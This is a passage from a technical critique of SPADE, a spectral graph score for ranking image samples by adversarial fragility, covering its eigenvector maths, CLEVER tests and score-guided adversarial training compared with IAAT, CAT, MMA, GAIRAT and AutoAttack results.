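Neither score uses the labels. In the four-sample example with r = 1, the unit-length eigenvector is (1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5)/√5 and its eigenvalue is 4. The eigenvector's entries for samples 1 and 4 differ by 3/√5, so edge 1-4 scores 4 × 9/5 = 7.2. The entries differ by 1/√5 across each of the other three edges, so those edges each score 4 × 1/5 = 0.8. Samples 1 and 4 each have one edge of each kind and score the average, 4.0, while samples 2 and 3 score 0.8.

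An edge score applies equally to both images the edge connects, so it can't show which of them is fragile. Averaging also dilutes the effect of a single bad edge. Here it roughly halves the 7.2, but for an image with 100 neighbours, that edge would contribute only a hundredth of its score to the average.

Cheng and colleagues treat an edge score as a proxy for the network's slope in the direction from one image to the other, and a sample score as a proxy for the size of the gradient near the image. But the edges only cover directions toward other natural images, and an attacker is not limited to those.

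### The cubic relation

According to their third theorem, an edge score is proportional to the cube of the edge's DMD if the edge aligns with a single leading eigenvector. The proof uses a second set of vectors uᵢ, the eigenvectors of L_X L_Y⁺, which have the same eigenvalues as the first set. They satisfy L_Y⁺uᵢ = λᵢL_X⁺uᵢ, and we can choose them so that uᵢ′L_X⁺uⱼ is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise.

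As before, let e be the vector with 1 at p, −1 at q and 0 elsewhere, and write it as e = Σ αᵢuᵢ. The two resistances become

R_X(p, q) = Σ αᵢ² and R_Y(p, q) = Σ λᵢαᵢ².

The DMD, γ = R_Y/R_X, is therefore a weighted average of the eigenvalues, with weights αᵢ². Each vᵢ is a multiple of L_Y⁺uᵢ, say vᵢ = βᵢL_Y⁺uᵢ, so vᵢ(p) − vᵢ(q) = αᵢβᵢλᵢ. Substituting this into the edge score gives

s(p, q) = Σ αᵢ²βᵢ²λᵢ³, summed from i = 1 to r.

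If the edge aligns with vector k, every other αᵢ is close to zero. Then γ ≈ λₖ and

s(p, q) ≈ αₖ²βₖ²γ³.

The cube appears, but its coefficient is not constant. One factor, αₖ², equals the input resistance R_X(p, q) for an aligned edge, which differs from edge to edge. The other, βₖ², depends on the length chosen for each eigenvector, which the theorem does not specify. In *SAGMAN*, Cheng and colleagues state the proportionality without the alignment condition. In *SALMAN*, Cheng and colleagues use the cube in a two-sided score for language models, and the proof again does not specify βₖ.

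Alignment is also rare. The vector e has only two nonzero entries, one for each sample in a pair, so each eigenvector uₖ can be an exact multiple of e for at most one edge. A symmetric kNN graph of 10,000 images with k = 10 has at least 50,000 edges.

In the four-sample example, edge 1-4 is exactly aligned, because L_Y(3, 1, −1, −3) = (2, 0, 0, −2). The other three edges are not exactly aligned, and the leading vector accounts for only a ninth of the input resistance of each. The DMD of edge 1-4 is three times theirs, so a cubic relation would make its score 27 times as high, but its actual score is only nine times as high.

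The relation can fail by much more when a network separates a large group. The earlier class of 1,000 images has 2,000 edges to other classes on the input graph and 10 on the output graph. An input edge that crosses the class boundary has a DMD of about 1.5. Suppose the leading eigenvector is roughly constant inside the class and outside it, with an eigenvalue of about 200. If we scale it so that v′L_Yv = 1, the squared jump at the boundary is 1/10, and every crossing edge scores about 20. Edges inside the class score close to zero, although their DMD may be only slightly lower than 1.5. The leading eigenvector accounts for only about 0.25% of a crossing edge's input resistance, so the edge is far from aligned with it.

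For this class, the score marks the edges that connect a badly separated group to its surroundings, which the DMD does not. It does so even when resistances on a large graph have become almost uninformative. But the score measures group separation, and should not be read as a power of the stretching between two particular images.

### How the scaling changes the ranking

The scaling condition determines βₖ. Since vₖ′L_Yvₖ = βₖ²λₖ, the condition v′L_Yv = 1 gives βₖ² = 1/λₖ, and the score of an aligned edge is R_X · γ². Since vₖ′L_Xvₖ = βₖ²λₖ², the condition v′L_Xv = 1 gives βₖ² = 1/λₖ², and the score is R_X · γ, which is the output resistance R_Y. For the score to be R_X · γ³, v′L_Yv must equal λ.

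| Scaling of v | Score of an aligned edge | Example, edge 1-4 | Example, each other edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| v′L_Yv = λ | R_X · γ³ | 48 | 5.33 |
| v′L_Yv = 1 | R_X · γ² | 12 | 1.33 |
| v′L_Xv = 1 | R_Y | 3 | 0.33 |
| v′v = 1 (unit length) | R_Y² · γ / ‖L_Y⁺e‖² | 7.2 | 0.8 |

The vector L_Y⁺e in the last row holds the voltages on the output graph when one unit of current flows from p to q. In the example, the vector is (1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5) and its squared length is 5, so the formula gives 9 × 4/5 = 7.2.

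With a single eigenvector, the scaling multiplies every score by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. For example, the ratio between the last two columns is 9 in every row. With two or more eigenvectors, the scaling changes the relative weight of each one. Summed over all input edges, eigenvector i contributes λᵢ³, λᵢ² or λᵢ under the first three scalings. If the two leading eigenvalues are 100 and 50, the first eigenvector supplies 89%, 80% or 67% of the total, respectively.

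The choice of eigenvector normalization can reverse the order of two edges. Suppose edge A aligns with an eigenvalue of 10 and has input resistance 0.1, while edge B aligns with an eigenvalue of 5 and has input resistance 0.3. A scores higher when v′L_Yv = 1 (10 versus 7.5), but B scores higher when v′L_Xv = 1 (1.5 versus 1).

Scaling eigenvectors to unit length also inflates the scores of edges around small groups. Suppose two eigenvectors have equal eigenvalues on a graph of 10,000 images. One splits the images into halves, so its entries are about 0.01 and −0.01, and its squared jump across the split is 0.0004. The other isolates a single image and has a squared jump close to 1, so that image's edges score about 2,500 times as high as the edges across the split. With v′L_Yv = 1 instead, the scores depend on how many output edges still connect the group to the rest, regardless of the group's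 size.

The exponent also affects how samples rank when edge scores are averaged into sample scores. Suppose two images have ten neighbours each. The first has one neighbour with a DMD of 5 and nine with a DMD of 1, while all of the second image's neighbours have a DMD of 2. The second image has the higher average DMD (2 against 1.4) and the higher average square (4 against 3.4), but the first has the higher average cube (13.4 against 8). A higher power gives more weight to large DMDs, so an image with one very high DMD can score above an image with moderate DMDs on every edge.

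The input resistance R_X raises the scores of sparsely connected images. On a large, well-connected graph, R_X is close to 1/d_p + 1/d_q for neighbours p and q of degrees d_p and d_q. Under either scaling that multiplies a power of γ by R_X, an edge between two images of degree 10 therefore scores about five times as high as an edge with the same DMD between two images of degree 50.

Computing the DMD itself does not require eigenvectors. The ranking needs resistances only for pairs joined by an input edge, and Cheng and colleagues mention a known random-projection method that approximates resistances with fast linear solvers. If the eigenvectors are scaled so that v′L_Xv = 1 and all N − 1 are used, the edge score equals the output resistance exactly, whether or not any edge is aligned. Keeping only the leading eigenvectors is useful because they respond to separated groups, while the full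 resistance between two nodes in a large graph mostly reflects their degrees.

### Distances across the highest-scoring edges

Cheng and colleagues first checked whether high-scoring edges join samples that are far apart on the output graph. Neighbours are one step apart on the input graph, so their DMD in shortest-path distance equals the length of the shortest path between them on the output graph. The table gives the average DMD for the 100 edges ranked highest by the leading eigenvector and for 100 random edges.

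| Dataset and k | Training radii | Top 100 edges | 100 random edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, k = 10 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 6.6, 6.1, 6.5, 7.7 | 3.1, 2.6, 2.5, 2.7 |
| MNIST, k = 20 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 5.1, 5.3, 5.6, 6.4 | 2.4, 2.3, 2.2, 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, k = 10 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 | 11.4, 11.5, 9.7, 12.5, 8.0 | 6.8, 6.4, 5.6, 5.5, 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10, k = 20 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 | 8.9, 9.0, 8.0, 10.5, 6.8 | 5.7, 5.0, 4.4, 4.3, 4.3 |

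The top edges have the longer average path in all 18 comparisons, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.9, so the eigenvector does find pairs that the network has moved apart.

Comparing the score with the path length checks the mathematics more than it checks robustness. Both come from the same two graphs, so some agreement is almost guaranteed, and the comparison involves no attack. The top 100 edges may also be less varied than 100 random ones. If the leading eigenvector separates two groups, many of its largest jumps will be between those groups, and the average over the top edges then describes a single fault in the network.

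### The most fragile classes

The second check averages the sample scores within each class. For an ordinary MNIST network, the digits 4 and 9 score highest. They are close together in a spectral embedding of the input graph but much further apart in an embedding of the output graph. After adversarial training, 4 and 9 are closer together in the output embedding, and 1 and 7 score highest.

Both pairs are plausible, because a few pixels can turn a 4 into a 9 or a 1 into a 7. An accurate network has to separate such images sharply, so an image with close neighbours in another class lies near the decision boundary. A high score therefore reflects the position of the image as much as a defect in the network.

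The change from one pair to the other is harder to interpret. Sample scores depend on the leading eigenvectors, so a severe separation of 4 and 9 can dominate the ranking and hide a milder one between 1 and 7. Once adversarial training reduces the separation of 4 and 9, 1 and 7 can move to the top even if their separation is no worse than before. The ranking compares samples within one network, so a class that rises in it has not necessarily become easier to attack.

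On CIFAR-10, the highest-scoring classes are automobiles and frogs for the ordinary network, and automobiles and trucks after adversarial training. Automobiles look like trucks but not frogs, so visual similarity explains only part of the result. For the network trained at radius 2, the classes merge into one cluster in the embedding. Cheng and colleagues take this to mean that the classes have become equally vulnerable. It could also mean that the leading eigenvectors no longer contain much information about class, which would make the sample ranking less useful for the most robust networks. Each class's accuracy under attack would distinguish the two explanations, but their comparison omits it.

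### CLEVER on the highest- and lowest-scoring images

Cheng and colleagues tested more directly whether a network is easier to fool on high-scoring images. They compared the CLEVER radii of the ten test images with the highest sample scores and the ten with the lowest, expecting smaller radii in the high-scoring group.

They repeated the test with a plain kNN graph, a sparsified kNN graph, a kNN graph built after principal component analysis (PCA), and a continuous kNN graph, which adjusts the neighbourhood size to the local density of samples. All four use k = 10.

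The table below covers eight networks. The MLP has one hidden layer, and the CNN has seven layers. The distilled network is a CNN trained by defensive distillation, an early defence in which a network learns from softened class probabilities. The last two MNIST networks each have two convolutional layers, one with ordinary training and the other with adversarial training at radius 0.3. Each cell gives the average Euclidean radius for the ten highest-scoring images, then for the ten lowest-scoring, except in the final column, which gives the average for 100 random test images.

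| Network | Plain kNN | Sparsified | PCA | Continuous kNN | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers, ordinary | 0.049, 20.5 | 0.964, 21.1 | 0.195, 21.7 | 0.784, 0.801 | 68.5 |
| MNIST, two layers, radius 0.3 | 0.112, 4.89 | 0.045, 5.57 | 0.034, 7.75 | 0.541, 0.712 | 0.431 |
| MNIST, MLP | 1.317, 1.715 | 0.432, 1.729 | 0.460, 1.564 | 0.555, 0.850 | 0.819 |
| MNIST, CNN | 0.379, 0.894 | 0.570, 0.983 | 0.525, 1.099 | 0.070, 0.204 | 0.721 |
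| MNIST, distilled | 0.408, 1.399 | 0.448, 1.306 | 0.377, 1.487 | 0.045, 0.100 | 0.865 |
| CIFAR-10, MLP | 0.213, 0.253 | 0.113, 0.253 | 0.535, 0.214 | 0.078, 0.129 | 0.219 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 0.141, 0.215 | 0.230, 0.167 | 0.214, 0.114 | 0.185, 8.94 | 0.072 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 0.318, 0.111 | 0.287, 0.111 | 0.245, 0.167 | 0.434, 0.075 | 0.130 |

On MNIST, all 20 comparisons go in the expected direction. On CIFAR-10, 7 of the 12 are reversed: those for the distilled network under all four graph constructions, the CNN under sparsification and PCA, and the MLP under PCA. The plain kNN graph does as well as any alternative, so more elaborate graphs do not improve the method's results on these colour photographs.

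The comparison with random images is less favourable. With the plain kNN graph, the CIFAR-10 CNN passes the first test, since 0.141 is below 0.215. But a typical image has a radius of 0.072, so the ten images ranked most fragile are about twice as robust as average. The MNIST MLP has the same problem, with a radius of 1.317 for the images ranked most fragile and 0.819 for a typical image.

The choice of k also matters here. In a separate comparison with k = 20, the average radius of the most fragile images on the MNIST MLP dropped from 1.317 to 0.590, below the random average. With that k, the selected images were more fragile than random ones for all five MNIST networks but for only one of the three CIFAR-10 networks.

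Some entries for the continuous kNN graph look like errors. On the MNIST CNN and the distilled MNIST network, even the ten lowest-scoring images have radii far below the random average. Cheng and colleagues also report each radius in the p = ∞ norm, and for these two networks the Euclidean radius is about 45 to 70 times the p = ∞ radius. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so the ratio should be at most √784, or 28, apart from sampling error. The limit for CIFAR-10 images is √3,072, or about 55, so some rows may belong to other networks. The radius of 8.94 for the CIFAR-10 CNN is also suspicious because it is more than 100 times the random average. These results are too doubtful to show whether a density-adjusted graph helps.

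CLEVER is also an imperfect measure of robustness. Its radii of about 20 for the ordinary two-layer network are hardly more credible than the impossible random average of 68.5. The large gap between 0.049 and 20.5 arises partly because CLEVER fails on some images. Averages of ten are sensitive to such failures, so medians would have been safer.

CLEVER ranks the two-layer networks in the wrong order on random images but in the right order on the ten images that are most fragile under the plain kNN graph. On those ten, the ordinary network scores 0.049 and the one trained for robustness scores 0.112. Cheng and colleagues suggest that testers can therefore run CLEVER on a few selected images and save most of the computation. But the right order appears only with the plain kNN graph. The ordinary network scores higher with the sparsified graph (0.964 against 0.045), PCA (0.195 against 0.034)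 and the continuous graph (0.784 against 0.541).

### Ten images out of ten thousand

Each average is taken over ten images, the top or bottom 0.1% of a 10,000-image test set. The 20 agreements on MNIST are not independent, because the four graph constructions were applied to the same five networks and may select some of the same images. If the scores contained no information, all five networks would agree by chance one time in 32. The three CIFAR-10 networks are too few to show whether the reversals come from the dataset, the architecture or the choice of images.

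The highest and lowest scores also provide little evidence about the middle of the ranking. A score could correctly identify a few unusual images and order the remaining 9,980 almost at random. Any method that sorts a whole training set by score needs the ranking to be accurate throughout.

In *Spectrally unstable nodes drive reliability failures in graph learning*, Wang (2024) used a better design for graph neural networks, where each sample is a node of a given graph. Wang divided the test nodes into ten equal groups by the same kind of node score and counted attack-induced failures, meaning nodes that a model classified correctly when trained and tested on the clean graph but wrongly when trained and tested on the attacked graph. Averaged over two citation networks and three architectures, the failure rate was 4.63% in the lowest-scoring group and 21.40% in the highest. Among nodes that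 were correct on the clean graph, the rates were 5.48% and 27.57%.

In all six settings, the failure rate was higher in the highest group than in the lowest, by a factor of between 2.1 and 33.2. Wang's result supports using the score to predict failure under a real attack, and it does not depend on CLEVER. The result does not transfer directly to images, because the attack rewires the edges of a graph instead of changing pixels. The same experiment on CIFAR-10 would require only a PGD attack on every test image and a failure count for each tenth of the ranking.

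### Dependence on the other samples

A sample's score depends on which other images are in the graph, as well as on the image itself and the network. If we remove sample 4 from the four-sample example, each of the three remaining samples has the other two as its nearest neighbours, both at the input and at the output. Both graphs become triangles, and every DMD and generalized eigenvalue is 1. Sample 1, which had one of the two highest scores, now has no distorted edges, although its pixels and the network's output on it haven't changed.

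Large datasets reduce this effect, since removing one image out of 60,000 rarely changes many neighbourhoods. It still affects images in sparse regions, whose few neighbours may be unrepresentative, and images whose only close neighbour in another class is missing from the sample. Mislabelled or damaged images can cause the opposite problem. If the network gives such an image an unusual output, the edges around it may get high scores and raise the scores of ordinary images next to it.

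Using only the leading eigenvectors also makes a sample's score depend on distant samples. An image far from the worst distortion in the dataset gets a score near zero from the first few eigenvectors, even if the network is sensitive around it. Adding a badly separated group elsewhere in the data can replace one of the r eigenvectors and push that image down the ranking. A larger r reduces this risk but makes the result depend more on the choice of scaling.

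For these reasons, scores from a training set are not comparable with scores from a test set, and a threshold chosen on one dataset does not carry over to another. To score a new input, the analyst must add it to both graphs and recompute or approximate the eigenvectors. Within one dataset, an analyst can measure how much the scores depend on the other samples by building the graphs from several random halves of the data and checking whether the images that the halves share are ranked in the same order.

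## Setting perturbation sizes in adversarial training by sample score

Adversarial training normally perturbs every image by up to the same radius. Cheng and colleagues use their sample scores to vary the radius, so that the network trains on larger perturbations of the images it handles worst. The scores only divide the training set into two groups at a chosen cutoff, so an image's rank within its group has no effect.

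### The procedure

1. Run a network on the training set, build the input and output graphs, and compute a score for every image.
2. Sort the images from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Give the first M images a larger perturbation radius and the rest a smaller one.
4. Train with PGD as usual, but keep each image's perturbation within its own radius.

If εᵢ is the radius of image i, the training problem becomes

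minimize over θ the average over i of [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ εᵢ of ℓ(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ].

For CIFAR-10, M is 45,000, or 90% of the training set, so the ranking determines which 5,000 images get the smaller radius.

Non-robust features are patterns that help predict an image's label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Cheng and colleagues justify the procedure by arguing that some samples contain more of these features than others, and that a high score identifies those samples. Training at a larger radius discourages the network from relying on any pattern an attacker could reverse within that radius, so high-scoring samples should benefit most from it.

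Scoring happens once, before training, and adds no computation to each training step. However, adversarial training changed which MNIST digits scored highest, so the initial ranking may not identify the images that most need a large radius later in training.

### The case against large radii near class boundaries

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, recommend nearly the opposite. They argue that an image close to a class boundary should get a smaller radius, because a large one can reach images that belong to another class. In their example, the region within 8/255 of a CIFAR-10 image of a bird contains images of deer. A network that learned to label the whole region "bird" would misclassify those deer.

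The four-sample example shows how a score-based ranking can cause this problem. Suppose an output of 1.5 separates two classes, so samples 1 and 2 have one label and samples 3 and 4 have the other. The samples form a square with sides of length 1, and the two with the highest scores, 1 and 4, are at adjacent corners. If these two get a Euclidean radius of 0.6 and the others get 0.3, the regions around samples 1 and 4 overlap, since 0.6 + 0.6 is more than 1. No classifier can be right throughout both regions, because the two samples have different labels. A uniform radius of 0.45 has the same average and causes no overlap. High scores often occur in neighbouring pairs because an edge score counts equally towards the samples at both ends.

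Real images are further apart than the argument implies. Yang and colleagues found that the closest two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in the p = ∞ norm. A uniform radius of up to 0.106, or 27/255, would therefore cause no conflict between training images, although unseen images could be closer together. On MNIST the closest such pair is 0.737 apart, so regions of radius 0.4 overlap for at least one pair.

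On CIFAR-10, a large radius is more likely to make training difficult than to make its goal impossible. In *CAT*, Cheng, Lei and colleagues (2020) trained three VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, at radii of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Under attacks of radius 0.01, all three classified more than 99% of the training images correctly, but their accuracy on test images was 69.79%, 69.06% and 66.04%, respectively. The larger radii therefore mainly made the networks generalize worse. Raising the uniform radius also lowered test accuracy in the SPADE experiments.

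Balaji and colleagues also had a different aim, which was to recover clean accuracy while giving up little robustness. The SPADE procedure is meant to increase robustness. The two methods give the larger perturbations to different images, but each choice could be right for its own aim.

### Accuracy under PGD

Cheng and colleagues compared score-guided training with two controls, one that assigns radii at random and one that uses a fixed radius. The table gives accuracy under the strongest attack they tried on MNIST, and under PGD on CIFAR-10.

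| Test | Guided by score | Random radii | Fixed radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, attack radius 0.4 | 88.46% | 83.09% | 70.23% |
| CIFAR-10, attack radius 8/255 | 53.61% | 51.77% | 51.79% |

On MNIST, score-guided training beats the fixed radius by 18.2 points. Random radii achieve 12.9 of those points, so about 70% of the improvement does not depend on ranking samples by score. On CIFAR-10, random radii make no difference, and the guided network beats both the fixed-radius and random-radius networks by about 1.8 points. Its clean accuracy is 81.38%, close to the 82% of ordinary PGD training at radius 8/255.

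A gap of 1.8 points is small enough for chance to matter. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) repeated PGD training three times on PreActResNet-18, a close variant of the ResNet-18 used with SPADE, and reported a standard deviation of 0.54 points in accuracy under attack. If the SPADE runs vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.76 points. The 1.8-point gap is a little more than twice that, which suggests a real effect but doesn't rule out chance.

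### Differences other than the ranking

The random control does not isolate the effect of the ranking, because the average radius also differs. The guided network gets the larger radius on 90% of the images, while the control gets it on only half if it draws the two radii with equal probability. If the radii were 8/255 and 4/255, for example, the average would be 7.6/255 for the guided network and 6/255 for the control.

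Training with a larger average radius can raise robustness by itself. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks at 1.1 and 1.2 times the radius of the test attack and found a marginal improvement. The CIFAR-10 gain from score-guided training is also marginal, so the difference in average radius could account for some or all of it.

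A fairer control would give the larger radius to 45,000 images chosen at random. This random assignment would match the score-guided one on about 82% of the images by chance, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Because the two would differ on only the remaining 18%, the ranking's effect would be small, and detecting it would probably take several training runs. Another control would reverse the ranking and give the smaller radius to the 5,000 highest-scoring images. If that worked just as well, the argument about non-robust features would no longer be supported.

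On CIFAR-10, the SPADE experiments follow Balaji and colleagues in skipping PGD for any image that the network currently misclassifies and training on the clean image instead. Such an image has an effective radius of zero, whatever its score. The clean test accuracy of 81% suggests that about a fifth of the training images are misclassified at some stage. If so, this rule affects about twice as many images as the 10% that get the smaller radius. It probably affects images near class boundaries most, so the procedure may perturb them less than its description implies.

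The MNIST result is harder to interpret because the text and the table of the SPADE paper give different training radii. These radii matter a great deal for an attack at 0.4, because training at a smaller fixed radius doesn't expose the network to perturbations that large. A control that includes larger perturbations has an advantage even without ranking the samples.

The ranking itself is also open to doubt. In the CLEVER comparisons, the images that SPADE ranked most fragile had the larger estimated radius in 7 of 12 CIFAR-10 cases. If the scores order CIFAR-10 images poorly, the gain needs a better explanation, and the average radius is an obvious candidate.

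### Other ways to treat images differently

Most other schemes judge an image by attacking it during training. Examples include instance-adaptive adversarial training (IAAT), from Balaji and colleagues, and customized adversarial training (CAT), which adds softened labels to a similar rule. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) sets each radius to the image's distance from the decision boundary. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GAIRAT, which keeps one radius and changes each image's weight in the loss. A related method, MAIL, also changes the weights.

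| Scheme | Measurement for each image | Treatment of images near a boundary |
|---|---|---|
| SPADE | Graph-based score, before training | Larger radius if the score is high |
| IAAT | Whether PGD succeeds close to the current radius | Smaller radius |
| CAT | Whether PGD succeeds at a slightly larger radius | Smaller radius and less label softening |
| MMA | Shortest perturbation that fools the network | Smaller radius |
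| GAIRAT | Number of PGD steps needed to fool the network | Larger weight |
| MAIL | Gap in probability between the true class and its strongest rival | Larger weight |

IAAT begins with a few rounds of training at a uniform radius, because an untrained network fails on nearly every image and the radii would otherwise shrink at once. It then runs PGD on each image at the previous radius and at that radius plus a small step γ. It picks the largest radius at which PGD fails to change the label, or the previous radius minus γ if PGD succeeds at both. The new radius is a weighted average of this value and the previous radius, which keeps it from changing abruptly.

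On CIFAR-10, IAAT raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 83.20% to 87.26%, while accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack fell from 42.36% to 41.16%. The loss of robustness was larger on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 gained almost 12 points of clean accuracy over training at a uniform radius of 16/255 but lost 13 points under attacks of that size. Smaller radii near boundaries improved clean accuracy, as Balaji and colleagues intended, but robustness fell under the largest attacks.

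In MMA, the radius is the margin

d(x, y) = min ‖δ‖ such that the network misclassifies x + δ.

Ding and colleagues show that lowering the loss at this shortest successful perturbation increases the margin. Finding that perturbation exactly is too hard, so they run PGD once and search along the resulting direction for the point where the prediction changes. Training ignores images whose margin exceeds a chosen maximum and uses the clean version of images the network misclassifies. Their analysis also shows that adversarial training with a fixed radius raises a lower bound on an image's margin if the radius is smaller than that margin. If the radius is larger, training raises only an upper bound, which may leave the margin itself unchanged.

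CAT starts every radius at zero and increases it by 0.005 whenever PGD fails at the increased radius, up to a limit of 8/255. It also mixes the correct label with random class probabilities, giving the random part a weight of 10εᵢ, or about 31% at the maximum radius. The reasoning is that an image perturbed as far as the decision boundary no longer supports a certain answer. In a comparison on VGG-16, the adaptive radius and the softened labels improved robustness only slightly on their own but greatly when combined. This result gives little support for adjusting the radius alone, as SPADE does.

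GAIRAT's weights can be extreme. Before normalization, the weight of an image that PGD first fools after κ of K steps is

w = (1 + tanh(a + 5(1 − 2κ/K))) / 2,

where a is a setting. With a = 0, an image that PGD fools at once has a weight near 1 and one that it fools halfway through has a weight of 0.5. An image that survives all K steps has a weight of about 1/22,000, so the network almost stops training on it. *SALMAN* later used sample scores as weights too, for fine-tuning language models.

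Researchers still disagree on whether to make the larger adjustments for robust or vulnerable images. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) gives much larger perturbation radii to images that are already robust. *Everyone Matters* is instead designed to move the decision boundary fastest away from the most vulnerable images, which is closer to the reasoning behind SPADE. BulletTrain (2021) varies the number of attack steps, using more on images near the boundary to speed up training.

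*Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) adjusts the radius for whole batches. It fine-tunes a small part of a pretrained model on embeddings, the vectors that represent the model's inputs, after moving them one step in the direction that should raise the loss. A step that is too long can overshoot and lower the loss, in which case the method divides the radius by ten and tries again. Checking the loss shows whether a perturbation is harmful, which a graph-based score computed before training cannot show.

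### Retests with stronger attacks

Cheng and colleagues tested their adversarially trained networks only against PGD. This is a serious limitation because several methods that treat individual images differently did well against PGD but lost their advantage under other attacks.

The usual test is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020. It combines four attacks and doesn't need tuning for each network. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one raising cross-entropy loss and the other raising a loss based on differences between class scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients. An image counts toward the network's score only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

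The loss based on score differences matters most for GAIRAT. If z_y is the score of the true class, its basic form is

−(z_y − largest score of any other class) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the ratio unchanged. Cross-entropy does change, so a network whose scores are all close together can mislead an attack that relies on it.

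Suppose the true class has a score of 1, the highest-scoring wrong class 0.8 and the eight other classes 0. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss pushes up each wrong class in proportion to its predicted probability, so only about 22% of the push goes to the class most likely to overtake the true one. If the attacker first multiplies all the scores by ten, that share rises above 99% and the predicted class doesn't change.

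Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) made this change to PGD in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, and GAIRAT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 53.76% to 43.89%. An ordinary adversarially trained network had 46.73% accuracy under standard PGD, and multiplying its scores only weakened the attack. GAIRAT's lead of seven points therefore became a deficit of about three. Running PGD for 200 steps did little to reveal the problem, so adding steps to the same attack is not a reliable check. The GAIRAT paper acknowledges that the method cannot defend equally well against every attack.

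Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern more widely in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*. They tested GAIRAT, MAIL, MMA and MART (which emphasizes misclassified images) on a PreActResNet-18. Almost all of these methods were more accurate than ordinary adversarial training under PGD, but they were less accurate under the worst attack for each image.

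Their explanation uses the margin between class scores. Ordinary adversarial training produced two groups of CIFAR-10 training images, one with large margins and one with small margins. The other methods produced a single group with margins near zero, because they reduced the margins of the easy images without increasing those of the difficult ones. As with the safe radius m/K, a smaller margin leaves an image less protected unless the Lipschitz constant also falls. Kanai and colleagues then used a different loss for the difficult images, which increased those images' margins and gave better results under AutoAttack than the methods they compared it with. Concentrating on difficult images can therefore work, depending on the loss applied to them.

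RobustBench, which ranks networks by accuracy under AutoAttack, gives further evidence. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, MMA reaches 41.44% and the ordinary PGD training of Mądry and colleagues reaches 44.04%, though MMA's network is smaller. GAIRAT reaches 59.64% with extra training images. An earlier method with the same architecture and extra unlabelled images, but without GAIRAT's weights, reaches 59.53%, so the weights add almost nothing. MART reaches 56.29% with that architecture.

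CAT is not in the RobustBench ranking. Its reported accuracy in 2020 was 73% under PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The version trained only on cross-entropy scored 73.38% under PGD but 61.88% under the C&W attack, which targets differences between class scores. A second version, trained partly against such differences, scored 71.67% under C&W. This would almost match the best result on RobustBench, which used a larger network and 300 million synthetic images. The CAT figures need an AutoAttack test before anyone relies on them.

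SPADE's procedure may avoid GAIRAT's failure because every image keeps the same weight in the loss. It could still shrink margins, since MMA also changes radii and had that problem. The gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack is also much larger than SPADE's gain. The PreActResNet-18 networks trained with ordinary PGD scored 46.95% under AutoAttack, while Cheng and colleagues report 51.79% under PGD for their fixed-radius ResNet-18. The training settings differ, so this gap of almost five points is only a rough guide. But the score-guided network's advantage would disappear if AutoAttack lowered its accuracy by just two points more than the control's.

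### The best CIFAR-10 results

As of April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench had 73.71% accuracy under attack with perturbations of up to 8/255 and 93.68% on clean images. It is a WideResNet-94-16 from a 2024 study of how robustness grows with network size and data. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June.

Another entry, MeanSparse, appears to do better, with 75.28% under AutoAttack, and Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calls it the most robust model based on that figure. However, even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. RobustBench also records the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved, which is 73.10% for MeanSparse. The stronger attack replaces one step of the network with a smoother one when it computes gradients, much as CLEVER's designers did for rounding.

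Bunzel also measured how much accuracy these networks lose on clean images. Across the 98 CIFAR-10 entries at this radius, published between 2018 and 2024, mean clean accuracy was 87.49% and mean accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.44%. Clean accuracy was on average 7.6 points lower than that of ordinary networks with the same or similar architecture. An ordinary ResNet-18 has a clean accuracy of 93.02% in Bunzel's reference data, so the score-guided network's 81.38% is almost 12 points lower.

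Training data has made a bigger difference than any per-sample scheme in these comparisons. All ten of the top RobustBench entries use at least one network trained with 20 million or more synthetic images. Even a small network, PreActResNet-18, reaches 58.50% when trained with 100 million synthetic images, more than 11 points above the same architecture trained with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10 alone.

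## Scoring graph neural networks and language models

SPADE joins samples that are separate vectors, such as images, into a kNN graph. The input to a graph neural network (GNN) already contains edges between samples, and an attacker can change those edges as well as the samples' features. A language model reads a sequence of words, and replacing one word with another is a discrete change with no smaller steps in between. SAGMAN adapts SPADE to GNNs, and SALMAN adapts it to language models. Both still compare two Laplacians, but they build the graphs differently.

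### Citation networks as input graphs

In a citation network such as Cora, each node is a paper, its features record which words the paper contains, and each edge is a citation. The usual task is to predict every paper's subject from a small number of labelled papers. A graph convolutional network (GCN), one of the simplest GNNs, computes a layer as

H = ReLU(ÂXW),

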